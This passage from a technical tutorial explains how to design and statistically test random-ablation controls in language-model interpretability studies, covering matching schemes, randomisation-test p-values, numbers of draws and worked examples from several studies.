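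Ablating the targeted latents lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random latents gave a rate of 4.2%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Targeted ablation hardly changed the quality of first attempts, which scored 27.4 out of 100 compared with 26.3 before, so the latents seem to affect whether the model restarts more than how well it answers. Every latent came from the same autoencoder, which reads a single layer, so the random set also matched the targeted set on layer automatically.

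This is reasonable evidence that removing just any 26 active latents would not cause the drop. The effect is small, however, at 1.0 point against the intact model and 1.4 points against the control. The 1.0 figure is safer because the rise under random ablation may be noise. Three random sets also give only a rough idea of how much the random effect varies.

The matching also has a weakness, because McKenzie and colleagues measured activity on normal answers but ran the experiment while pushing the model off topic. The targeted latents were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in episodes without self-correction. Random sets that were equally active on normal answers may therefore have been much less active than the targeted set during off-topic passages. It is generally better to measure activity under the conditions of the experiment, unless the experiment is testing the change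 in activity itself.

### Matching on weight size

Some studies remove single weights instead of whole neurons. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for weights that make a model give up a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one or expresses doubt. They scored each weight w by

score = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, averaged over examples of the behaviour

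where ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic answer, which is higher when the model finds that answer less likely. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if w were zero. After protecting the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, they zeroed the 1,000 with the highest rank in each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Because the score is proportional to w, large weights have an advantage. Zeroing a large weight is also a bigger change to the model than zeroing a small one. Shapira and colleagues therefore built a control from weights of similar size:

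1. Within each weight matrix, they sorted all the weights by absolute size into ten equal bins.
2. They counted the targeted weights in each bin of each matrix.
3. They drew the same number of other weights, uniformly, from the same bins.
4. They set all 1,000 to zero at once.

Users' suggestions and doubts changed Llama's answers to 57.4% of questions before the intervention, 37.5% after targeted removal and 57.4% after random removal. The pattern was the same with new wordings, another set of questions and different kinds of pressure. Across 24 comparisons in the two models, targeted removal lowered the rate by 17 to 38 percentage points, while random removal never changed it by more than half a point.

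This rules out the explanation that zeroing any weights of that size in those matrices would make the model less compliant. That explanation was never very likely, because the 1,000 weights were about one in ten million of those available, fewer than in a single row of one matrix. It would be surprising if zeroing so few at random made a visible difference.

A more serious rival explanation is that the targeted weights carry more signal. A weight's effect depends on the input it multiplies, and the derivative in the score is larger when that input is large. Two weights of the same size can therefore contribute very different amounts, and matching on w does not remove this difference. A stricter version would match on the size of w times its typical input.

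The top bin also covers a wide range of sizes. If a matrix's weights followed a normal distribution, the top tenth by absolute size would begin at about 1.6 standard deviations and average about 2.1. A targeted weight at 4 standard deviations would typically be matched with one about half as large. Splitting the top bin further, for instance into the top 1% and 0.1%, would give closer matches.

The same method works for neurons if the researcher sorts them within each layer by the length of their value vectors vᵢ. A neuron with a value vector twice as long changes the output twice as much for the same change in activation.

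### Matching on displacement

An ablation can move some neurons further from their usual activations than others. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selects neurons whose activations on one language overlap little with their activations on the rest. To ablate a neuron linked to French, it sets the activation to the neuron's average over the other six languages. The targeted neurons therefore move a long way, because they were selected for the gap between languages that the ablation moves them across. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiment with Spanish gender, the random neurons also moved less than the targeted ones, which made them a poorly matched control.

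The paper deals with it by moving random neurons just as far:

1. For each language, measure the gap between the targeted neurons' average activation on that language and their average on the others, in standard deviations.
2. Draw random neurons with the same count in each layer.
3. Move each one away from its own average on the language by the same number of standard deviations, in the same direction.

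The gaps ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations. The outcome was the rise in the model's loss on text, averaged over the seven languages. For the random neurons, it was also averaged over three draws.

| Intervention in Llama-3.1-8B | Rise in loss, target language | Rise in loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted neurons | 1.198 | 0.006 |
| Random neurons, same displacement | 0.013 | 0.013 |

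A rise of 1.198 means that the model's probability for the correct next token typically falls to less than a third of its original value. Ablating the random neurons produced about 1% of this rise and harmed all languages equally. Halving their displacement reduced the rise to 0.006. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the rise was 0.010 for random neurons and 1.395 for targeted ones.

Chinese is an exception to the average. The targeted effect was only 0.009 and the random effect 0.001, so neither intervention did much, despite the 15-fold difference between them. The method found only 27 neurons specific to Chinese, and most of the neurons it linked to Chinese are shared with other languages.

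Displacement matching rules out the explanation that moving any neurons this far from their usual values would do the damage. The two sets can still differ in absolute displacement, because two standard deviations is a change of 1 for a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.5 but only 0.1 for one with 0.05. The random neurons may also have had shorter value vectors, in which case the same change would have affected the output less.

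Targeted ablation may also cause what Li and Janson would call spoofing, where an activation typical of other languages misleads the model into treating French text as something else. Moving a random neuron just as far does not have this effect. The control therefore shows that it matters which neurons move, but it can't separate the loss of correct information about the language from the addition of false information.

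### Matching on the size of the removed vector

The most direct way to equalise the disturbance is to match what ablation removes from the model. For a targeted set in one layer, this is the sum of (hᵢ − c)vᵢ over the ablated neurons. The norm of this sum depends on the neurons' activations, replacement values and value vectors.

The length of the total vector removed also depends on whether the neurons write in similar directions. If 100 neurons each contribute a vector of length 1, the total has length 100 when the vectors point the same way, but only 10 when they are at right angles to each other. Neurons that work together may write in similar directions, whereas the directions of random neurons are usually close to right angles. A control that matches each neuron's contribution separately can therefore remove a much shorter total vector than the targeted ablation does.

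A researcher can match the total as follows:

1. Measure the average length of the removed vector for the targeted set, in each layer, over a sample of text.
2. Draw a random set with the same count in each layer and measure its removed vector in the same way.
3. Swap neurons in and out at random until the lengths agree to within, say, 5%.
4. Start again from a fresh draw for the next random set.

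A random set may not be able to match both the number of neurons and the length of the removed vector if the targeted neurons are the strongest in their layer, because no other set of the same size removes as much. The researcher then has to choose which to match, and should report the choice.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a norm-matched control with sparse-autoencoder latents. They compared a model's activations when it answered a question directly with those when it answered after writing out its reasoning. They targeted the latents active in both cases, removed them from the direct-answer activations, and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

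For comparison, they removed random latents that were active only in the direct answer, chosen so that the removed vector had a similar length. Restricting the draw to active latents mattered because most latents are exactly zero on any given token, and removing those would change nothing. Removing the random sets had an effect close to zero, while removing the shared latents had a large one, and the length of the removed vector alone can't explain this difference.

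However, Wang and colleagues also removed the same number of latents chosen only for having the highest activations, and this did slightly more damage than removing the shared ones. A method that ignored the written reasoning would therefore have found a set at least as important to the answer. The shared latents matter, but it is less clear that they matter because they are shared.

Norm matching can also overturn a result that would otherwise look like strong evidence. Besides ablating neurons, Zhao and colleagues shifted the neurons' activations towards the average for one group of speakers. The models' answers changed steadily as the shifts grew. But after correction for multiple tests, the changes were not significantly larger than those from random shifts of the same norm, so they based their claim on ablation alone.

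Even when the lengths are equal, the directions can differ. Later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than to others, whatever the task, so a targeted set that happened to lie along a sensitive direction would do more harm than its controls. Tests on unrelated tasks can help detect this.

### Which neurons to leave out of the pool

Researchers usually exclude the targeted neurons from the random draw. This barely matters at small budgets, because two independent draws of 459 neurons from the 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B would share about half a neuron on average. At a budget of 10%, without the exclusion, about a tenth of the random set would be targeted neurons, which would make the effects of the two ablations look more alike.

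Excluding neurons that came close to selection has a larger effect. Suppose a researcher targets the 459 neurons that a method ranks highest, but removes the top 50,000 from the pool before drawing the controls. If only the targeted neurons were removed, about 50 of the 459 neurons in each random set would come from the rest of the top 50,000. Suppose also that ablating each of those 50 lowers accuracy by 0.04 points and ablating any other neuron in the set lowers it by 0.002 (invented figures, assuming that the effects add). Random ablation would then lower accuracy by about 2.8 points without the wider exclusion and 0.9 points with it. If targeted ablation lowers accuracy by 10 points, the wider exclusion increases the gap from 7.2 points to 9.1, even though the targeted set is the same.

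Excluding task-related neurons from the random pool can make sense if the aim is to measure the general damage from removing neurons that have nothing to do with the task, because related neurons would contaminate that control. But localisation means that the task depends on a small set of neurons, and the neurons just below the cut-off are the best evidence against such a claim. Excluding them makes the control less likely to contradict it.

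A fair approach is to exclude only the targeted neurons from the main control and report any wider exclusion as a second result. The researcher can also draw a control from the near misses alone, in this example the neurons ranked 460 to 50,000. If ablating neurons drawn from this range does nearly as much harm as ablating the top 459, the cut-off is arbitrary and the task depends on far more neurons than the targeted set contains.

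The displacement control for language neurons used a wider exclusion, leaving out all neurons that either the new method or an older one had selected. Together these were less than 2% of the model's neurons, so few would have entered a random draw anyway. The exclusion is unlikely to explain much of the nearly hundredfold gap.

### When matching removes the effect

Matching the random sets more strictly can make the control worse. If a researcher matches on the property that makes the targeted neurons matter, the random sets will contain neurons that do the same job, and the gap between the effects of targeted and random ablation will shrink even when the hypothesis is right.

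Suppose again that the targeted neurons help a model recall capital cities. Matching the random neurons to them by activity on general text removes a confound, because ablating neurons that are active on most text may do more harm wherever they are in the model. Matching by activity on questions about capitals is riskier, because neurons that respond to those questions as strongly as the targeted ones may well be part of the same mechanism, and ablating them would then lower accuracy too. If the targeted and random ablations had similar effects, it could mean that the selection method failed, or that it worked but the random set included other neurons from the same mechanism.

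Zhao and colleagues discuss this problem for their own controls. They matched neurons on activity across both groups of speakers combined, but the activity-matched neurons still kept part of the difference between the groups, which is the effect under study. In several cases the difference was as large as in the targeted set or larger. Zhao and colleagues treat the layer-matched sets as the right comparison for testing whether influence over the answer is concentrated in a few neurons or spread evenly. They argue that the closer matches help show which part of the selection gives the neurons their influence.

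That division is sensible, but researchers should still run the stricter control. If ablating other, equally active neurons does just as much harm, they can still claim that a few neurons have a large influence, but not that the neurons' link to the task explains it. A useful rule is to match the sets on properties that the selection method favours for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, and to leave unmatched the property that the hypothesis is about. Researchers should decide which properties to match before seeing the results.

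Close matching also leaves few neurons to draw from. Sorting Llama-3.1-8B's neurons by layer and into ten bins each for frequency, average activation and weight size gives 32,000 groups, with an average of about 14 neurons each. Targeted neurons are often extreme on several of these measures at once, so their groups may hold only one or two others. Repeated draws would then keep selecting the same neurons, making the random effects look more consistent than they are. Wider bins avoid this but give looser matches. Either way, readers need to know the average of each matched property for the targeted and random sets, and how many different neurons appear across all the random sets.

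## How many random draws to take and how to test the difference

Evaluating each random set takes as much computation as evaluating the targeted one, so researchers tend to draw very few. McKenzie and colleagues drew three, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues drew four. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses five. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) also mostly uses five, with ten in one closer check and a single draw for some controls. A few draws are enough to show an enormous gap, but they give only a rough estimate of how often a random set would do as much damage as the targeted one.

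### The randomisation test

The usual way to test the difference is to add the targeted effect to the list of random effects and see how close to the top it comes. The researcher:

1. fixes the outcome, the expected direction of the change and the rule for drawing random sets;
2. ablates the targeted set and measures its effect;
3. draws N random sets by the rule, ablates each on the same prompts with the same generation seeds, and measures each effect;
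4. counts the random effects that are at least as large as the targeted one, including ties, and calls this number b;
5. computes p = (1 + b) / (N + 1).

If 2 of 99 random sets do at least as much damage as the targeted set, p = 3/100 = 0.03.

The extra 1 is there because the targeted set counts as one of the draws. If the selection method did no better than picking neurons by the random rule, the targeted set would be another random set, equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top b + 1 places would be (b + 1)/(N + 1).

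Many people compute b/N instead, but *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this gives p-values that are too small. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the result counts as significant whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, when there is no real difference. b/N can also be exactly zero, a p-value that no finite number of draws can justify.

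A small p-value in an ablation study is evidence only that the targeted set is not a typical product of the rule used to draw the random controls. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) discusses Ronald Fisher's experiment on whether a woman could taste if the tea or the milk had gone into the cup first. Fisher's test is valid because the experimenter put the eight cups in random order. In an ablation study, researchers draw the controls at random, but they don't choose the targeted neurons at random. If the drawing rule ignores how active neurons are, the targeted set may stand out only because its neurons are more active.

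### What a given number of draws can show

The smallest possible p is 1/(N + 1), which occurs when no random set matches the targeted effect. Even then, some of the sets not drawn might match it. If a share s of all possible random sets matches it, the chance of missing them all in N draws is (1 − s)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for s gives the upper limit in the last column.

| Random sets drawn | Smallest possible p | Share of random sets that could still match the targeted effect (95% upper limit) |
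|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 63% |
| 5 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 45% |
| 10 | 1/11 = 0.091 | 26% |
| 19 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 15% |
| 99 | 1/100 = 0.01 | 3% |
| 320 | 1/321 = 0.0031 | 0.9% |
| 999 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 | 0.3% |

If ablating the targeted set does more damage than ablating any of five randomly drawn sets, p = 0.17, and nearly half of all random sets might still do as much damage as the targeted one. Reaching p = 0.05 requires at least 19 random draws.

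*CircuitLens* (2026) compares 46 selected attention heads with six random sets matched by layer, measuring how much ablating each set reduces one trained model's advantage over another. Of the seven sets, the selected heads had the largest effect on one mathematics benchmark, Minerva, and the third largest on two others, GSM8K and OlympiadBench. These ranks would give p-values of 1/7 = 0.14 and 3/7 = 0.43, so even the Minerva result is weak evidence.

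Nineteen draws are also risky, because the result misses significance at 0.05 if even one random set has an effect at least as large as the targeted set's. Suppose 2% of all random sets would have an effect that large. The chance that none of the 19 draws does is 0.98¹⁹, or 68%, so about a third of such studies would miss significance. With 99 draws, the result is still significant if up to four random sets have an effect that large, and about 95% of studies would reach significance. About a hundred draws is therefore a reasonable target for a single comparison.

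A researcher can save computation when the result is clearly negative by deciding in advance to stop once, say, 10 random sets have matched the targeted effect. The p-value is then 10 divided by the number of draws so far. If the tenth match comes at draw 40, p is 0.25 and there is little point in continuing.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use a stricter test. They studied circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that are thought to carry out a task. Their null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of cases. They drew 100 random circuits, so the real one has to beat at least 96 of them to reject this at the 5% level. Beating 95 isn't enough, because a circuit that beats 90% of random ones in the long run would do at least that well 5.8%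 of the time. The test is useful because it supports a claim about how unusual the circuit is, and researchers can choose a share other than 90%.

More draws can't make up for a poorly chosen pool. Shi and colleagues tested four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. Removing each one did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model instead, the difference was no longer significant for one of the four.

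The draws also need to be independent. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removes up to thousands of heads in five random orders and measures performance at 19 points along each. The paper notes that these sequences are nested, so heads removed at one step stay removed at every later one. This is an easy way to draw a curve for comparison, but the 95 measurements are not independent draws. If an order happens to remove an important head early, performance will be low at every later point.

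### Testing many concepts at once

A study that tests many facts or concepts needs more draws, because some will pass by chance and correcting for this requires smaller p-values. The Holm correction keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 16 concepts, the smallest must be at most 0.05/16 = 0.003125, the next at most 0.05/15, and so on until one fails. That one and all larger p-values count as not significant.

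Since p can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1), no concept can pass with fewer than 319 draws. With 320 draws, the smallest possible p is 1/321 = 0.003115, which just meets the limit. For m concepts the minimum is 20m − 1 draws, or 1,999 for 100 concepts.

With the minimum number of draws, no concept can pass unless at least one concept's targeted set does more damage than every random set. With 1,999 random sets and 16 concepts, a concept could meet the strictest limit even if five random sets did as much damage as its targeted set (6/2,000 = 0.003). If all targeted sets have the same size and use the same drawing rule, the researcher can ablate each random set once and measure its effect on all the concepts. The p-values will then be correlated, but the Holm correction remains valid.

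Computing p as b/N is particularly harmful here. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 facts with 100 random sets each, and no targeted set is better than random. About 10 targeted sets will still beat all 100 of their random sets by luck and receive a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth warn that a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple tests.

### A worked case: Python constructs in OpenCoder

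Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used hundreds of random draws to test neurons linked to Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 MLP neurons (6,144 in each of 24 layers). For each construct, such as the "for" loop, Wilam generated code that used the word in its normal role and code that used it elsewhere, such as in a comment. The construct's "carrier set" was the 5% of neurons (7,373) whose activation differed most between the two kinds of code, relative to their usual variation.

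The ablation test covered 16 constructs whose grammar fixes a later token. For example, Python requires a colon after "try". Wilam zeroed the carrier set, measured the rise in the model's loss at those positions, and subtracted the average rise caused by zeroing random sets of the same size. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of x nats multiplies the model's probability for the correct token by e^(−x).

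| Training so far (tokens) | Median extra loss over the random mean (95% interval) | Constructs above the random mean | Sign test | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats (0.02 to 0.14) | 12 of 16 | p = 0.038 | 2 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 nats (0.03 to 0.66) | 14 of 16 | p = 0.002 | 8 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 nats (0.10 to 0.70) | 14 of 16 | p = 0.002 | 8 of 16 |

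The last column comes from a separate test with 320 random sets, and the other columns use 200. By the end of training, removing a typical carrier set cut the probability of the correct token by about a third more than removing an average random set did. The effects varied a lot, and for "try" the extra loss was 5.95 nats, which divides the probability by almost 400.

The sign test's null hypothesis is that each carrier set has an even chance of landing above the random mean. Under that hypothesis, 14 or more of 16 would do so with probability 137/65,536, or 0.002. This is good evidence that carrier sets in general matter more than random ones, but not that any particular set does. The last column is the relevant one for individual constructs. Eight of the 16 carrier sets were above every random set at the end of training, and the count was still eight after a Holm correction. Six others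 were above the random mean, but at least one random set matched each of them.

At least two did, assuming Wilam used the formula above. Once eight constructs have passed, the ninth needs a p of at most 0.05/8 = 0.00625. A single matching random set would give 2/321 = 0.00623, which is just low enough to pass.

A few very damaging random sets pull the mean above the median, so a random set has less than an even chance of exceeding the mean, which makes the sign test harder to pass. But the test also assumes that the 16 results are independent, and some carrier sets share many neurons. Removing one group of shared neurons could raise the loss on several constructs at once, which would make the test easier to pass. The random sets also match the carrier sets only in size, so differences in layer and activity might explain part of the gap.

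A smaller run with 20 random sets gave similar medians of 0.08, 0.27 and 0.40 nats. At the first checkpoint, however, 13 constructs were above the random mean instead of 12, which would lower the sign test's p from 0.038 to 0.011. Twenty draws therefore seem enough to estimate the typical gap here, but not to test single constructs, because the smallest possible p for each would be 0.048.

The carrier sets also changed throughout training. According to Wilam's *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), in the fully trained model, removing the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens did no detectably greater harm than removing a random set. A targeted set is therefore valid only for the checkpoint at which it was selected.

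### Long tails and z-scores

Studies often summarise the comparison as a z-score, which is the targeted effect minus the random mean, divided by the standard deviation of the random effects. Wilam avoided z-scores because a few random sets hit neurons that the whole model depends on and did far more damage than the rest. At the two later checkpoints, the standard deviation kept growing as the number of draws increased, so the z-score had no stable denominator.

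This can mislead badly. Suppose 99% of random sets raise the loss by about 0.1 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other 1% raise it by 5 nats. The targeted set raises it by 0.5 nats.

| Random sets drawn | Very damaging sets among them | Standard deviation | z-score | p from the randomisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 8.0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 3/201 = 0.015 |

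If 1% of random sets do more damage than the targeted set, a sample of 20 will miss all of them about four times in five. A z-score of 8 from such a sample would imply a p-value below one in a trillion if the effects were normally distributed, far below the true proportion of 1%. With 200 draws, the z-score suggests that the targeted set is unremarkable, although it does more damage than 99% of them. The randomisation test gives sensible answers in both cases because it depends only on the ranking, not on how far the extreme sets lie from the others.

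In this example the standard deviation would eventually settle near 0.49. It would keep rising if even rarer sets did even more damage, because larger samples would include more extreme values.

Excluding the extreme random sets as outliers would be a mistake, because they were drawn by the same rule as the others and show what removing that many neurons can do. It is better to plot every random effect and report the median, the largest value and the share of random sets that match the targeted effect. A standard deviation estimated from only five draws is unreliable even if the effects are normally distributed, since the true value could plausibly be nearly three times the estimate.

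### Five draws in a study of repetition loops

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, tried to stop Google's Gemma 4 models from getting stuck when writing long lists. Asked for all 88 constellations, for example, one model gave mostly correct names for 47 entries and then wrote "Volans" for the rest. They looked for small parts of each model whose alteration reduced the loops:

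- in E4B, they zeroed the output weights of three neurons, which has the same effect as zero ablation;
- in 31B, they did the same to 1,062 neurons;
- in 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, they switched off three experts;
- in E2B, they reversed the sign of one neuron's output and tripled another's, so this edit is not an ablation.

For each model they also made five random edits, applying the same operation to the same number of units in the same layers. They tested everything on new prompts and seeds, collecting 48 answers from each model with its "thinking" mode on and 48 with it off. The last column shows the result of the randomisation test on their counts, treating fewer loops as a larger effect.

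| Model and thinking mode | Loops before editing (of 48) | After the selected edit | After random edits: mean (range) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B, on | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) | 1/6 |
| E4B, off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) | 1/6 |
| 31B, on | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) | 1/6 |
| 31B, off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) | 5/6 |
| E2B, on | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) | 5/6 |
| E2B, off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) | 1/6 |
| 26B, on | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) | 3/6 |
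| 26B, off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) | 5/6 |

The selected edit removed more loops than any of the five random edits in four of the eight settings. For 26B, and for E2B with thinking on, its result fell within the random range, and 31B with thinking off had no loops to remove. For 26B with thinking on, the selected edit reduced the number of loops from 5 to 2, but random edits reduced it to 2.4 on average. Without that control, the reduction would have looked like a success. Any change to the model alters the text it generates, so some answers that used to loop will stop looping by chance.

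Lazaridis and colleagues say that five draws are "not enough samples for a calibrated randomization test". They treat their selection method as a source of candidates wherever the selected edit doesn't beat the controls. The four wins are stronger evidence together than separately. If all eight settings were independent and every selected edit were no better than random, the probability of four or more wins would be about 3%. But each model's two modes used the same random edits, so this figure is probably too low.

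### Random sets, prompts and seeds

The result of an ablation experiment varies with the random sets, the prompts and the seeds used to generate answers. More data of one kind doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the others. Suppose a researcher averages the gap between the targeted effect and the random effects over N random sets and J prompts. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of this average is roughly

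σ²_sets / N + σ²_prompts / J + σ²_rest / (N × J)

where σ²_sets is the variance between random sets, σ²_prompts is the variance of the gap between prompts, and σ²_rest covers everything else. With one random set, the first term stays at σ²_sets even with a million prompts.

A test that compares results only across texts treats the random control as fixed, so it can't show what would happen with different random neurons. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses such a test to compare targeted and random ablation text by text over 100 texts, with p-values as low as 5 × 10⁻⁸⁹. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing one targeted set for English changed the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) to 0.963 times its normal value, while the matched random control changed it to 1.044 times. The p-value for the difference was 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

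But the random control for another English set gave 0.954, so the targeted result lies between the two controls. The control sets may differ in size, which could explain some of the gap between them. Even so, the tiny p-value is not evidence that this targeted set is unusual among random sets.

Prompts can matter just as much. In Lazaridis and colleagues' test, the selected edit reduced E4B's loops by 16.7 percentage points compared with the unedited model, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 25.0 when they resampled individual answers. But the answers came from only six prompts, and resampling the prompts first, then the seeds within each, gave a wider interval of −2.1 to 49.0. Neither interval includes variation between random edits, because the comparison was with the unedited model.

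Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) faced a limit on p for a different reason in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that promote errors in five parts of a citation. Suppressing these neurons gave 82.8% accuracy on titles, compared with 59.9% when suppressing random neurons. It also gave better results on authors, years and DOIs, while venues were practically tied.

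They repeated the random control five times, but the significance test compared averages across the five parts of the citation. One pair was tied and left out. The other four all differed in the expected direction, which gives a one-sided p of 1/2⁴ = 0.0625, the smallest possible with four pairs. Drawing more random sets would have made the averages more precise but couldn't have lowered p.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports both kinds of test for one attention head in Gemma 4 31B, on a reinforcement-learning task. Removing the head lowered the score by 53.3 points, the fourth-largest drop among the 32 heads in its layer. Since the experiment covered every head, p is exactly 4/32 = 0.125. The paper also repeats the training with five seeds, and each time removing the selected head did more damage than removing a single control head (p = 0.039). This second result is evidence that the difference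 between these two heads persists across retraining, but it doesn't show that the selected head is exceptional, especially as the control head ranked only 23rd of 32.

The simplest way to keep these sources apart is to average each set's effect over all prompts and seeds, then run the randomisation test on those averages, one per set. The researcher can then resample the prompts and check whether the targeted set keeps its rank.

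### Reporting checklist

- The number of random sets for each targeted set, the rule and pool used to draw them, and whether each budget had fresh draws.
- Every random effect, in a plot or data file, with the median and the largest.
- The targeted effect's rank, the formula for p and the smallest p that the number of draws allows.
- The number of concepts, models and budgets tested, and the correction for multiple tests.
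- The numbers of prompts and generation seeds, and an interval that resamples whole prompts.
- What each p-value or error bar varies: random sets, prompts, seeds or training runs.

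## What small and large effects of random removal show

Random ablation often barely changes a model's answers. This would usually happen even if the model depended completely on 90 neurons out of a million, because a random draw would almost always miss them. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the model spreads its knowledge over so many neurons that no small group matters much.

A small random effect has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same model.

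| Explanation | Why random ablation does little | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Many small contributions | Each neuron adds a little, so losing 0.1% of them costs about 0.1% of the total | Damage grows steadily with the budget and varies little between draws |
| Duplicate copies | Other neurons hold the same information | Removing all the copies together does more harm than the separate removals added up |
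| Compensation by later layers | Later components change their output and offset the loss | Damage grows when the researcher holds later components at their intact outputs |
| Idle neurons | The ablated neurons are inactive on the test inputs | Damage grows when the draw is limited to neurons active on those inputs |
| A missed critical group | The draw contains too few of the neurons that matter | A targeted search, or a rare random draw, does far more damage than the others |

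Knowledge is distributed if many neurons each contribute a little to it, or if the model stores duplicate copies of it. Knowledge could be tightly localised even if other neurons compensate for the removed ones, the removed neurons were idle, or the removal missed the critical group.

Randomly chosen neurons are probably often idle on the test inputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that attention heads make a significant direct contribution to predicting the next word on only a small fraction of tokens, so they studied each head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Measuring the size of the removed vector on the test inputs would show whether a random set was idle.

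### Ninety keystone neurons against ninety random ones

The clearest case of a missed critical group is in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. The researchers gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and a problem in another language. They recorded each neuron's average absolute activation during the model's response and then:

1. ranked the neurons within each weight matrix of each layer, separately for each prompt;
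2. kept the most active fraction for each prompt;
3. discarded any neuron that did not make the cut for all four prompts;
4. zeroed a growing share of the rest, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's abilities collapsed.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method picked 90 of 1,245,184 neurons (0.0072%), counting attention channels as neurons. When it was repeated with five different groups of prompts, the neurons it picked overlapped by 97% on average.

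| Test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Intact | 90 keystone neurons zeroed | 90 random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.3% | 0% | 70.6% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 49.6% | 0% | 48.6% |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 79.2% | 0% | 77.0% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 53.2% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on web text (C4) | 11.8 | 522 | 11.8 |

Zeroing the keystone neurons reduced scores on all four benchmarks to zero in each of the 19 models tested. A model that had only lost knowledge could still score about 25% on MMLU by guessing among the four options, so these models must have stopped producing usable answers. Because these neurons matter for the model's output in general, the result is evidence that a model can depend on a tiny group of neurons, but not that they store any particular knowledge.

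The paper also reports stricter controls. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 1,077 keystone neurons.

| Neurons zeroed (1,077 each time) | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 63.2% |
| Random | 74.5% | 68.8% | 84.0% | 62.7% |
| Random, all from one type of matrix (range over six types) | 74.0–79.5% | 62.8–76.4% | 80.2–87.4% | 55.6–61.9% |
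| Largest weight norms | 45.2% | 10.8% | 32.4% | 20.0% |
| Keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Concentrating the random neurons in one type of matrix made little difference, so the type of matrix alone doesn't explain the collapse. The lowest scores came from the attention key and value matrices, which are the smallest in this model, so 1,077 neurons are a larger share of them.

On MATH500, ablating random neurons lowered the score by 6 points, ablating neurons with high weight norm lowered it by 64, and ablating the keystone neurons lowered it by 74.8. A researcher who ran only the random control would report a gap of 69 points between it and the keystone neurons, but the gap to the high-norm control is 11. High-norm ablation had a smaller effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where zeroing 90 neurons lowered the MATH500 score from 49.6% to 29.5%. Weight norm therefore explains some of the damage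 but not the complete collapse.

The paper doesn't include random sets of equally active neurons as a control. The method selects strongly active neurons, and the paper's plots show that keystone neurons have a high average activation that varies little. Without this control, it's unclear whether the effect of removal depends on the neurons being among the most active on all four kinds of prompt, or whether removing any set of very active neurons would have the same effect.

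In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers also fixed each keystone neuron at its average over a response, or at its value on the response's first token. All four scores were still zero, so the collapse does not depend on setting the neurons to zero. They then replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and matrix, and the scores were zero again. Perplexity on web text rose to about 3,650, compared with 522 under zero ablation, probably because the substitute neurons added false signals as well as removing the real ones.

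### The same random set can look harmless or harmful

In Qwen3-8B, the random control zeroed 126 neurons, about 0.01% of the total. The model's MMLU score went from 82.1% to 82.4%, and its MGSM score also rose slightly, but its MATH500 score fell from 94.2% to 63.8%. The measured effect of random removal therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and testing on only one can mislead.

Other models show the same split. Random ablation lowered MATH500 from 94.6% to 58.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 81.6% to 58.6% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, while neither lost more than 2 points on MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 1 point on MATH500. The models that lost most tend to write long solutions, which may give a small disturbance many chances to cause an error, but this is a guess that the study did not test. The study also reports no spread for these random controls, so one unlucky draw of neurons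 could account for any single figure.

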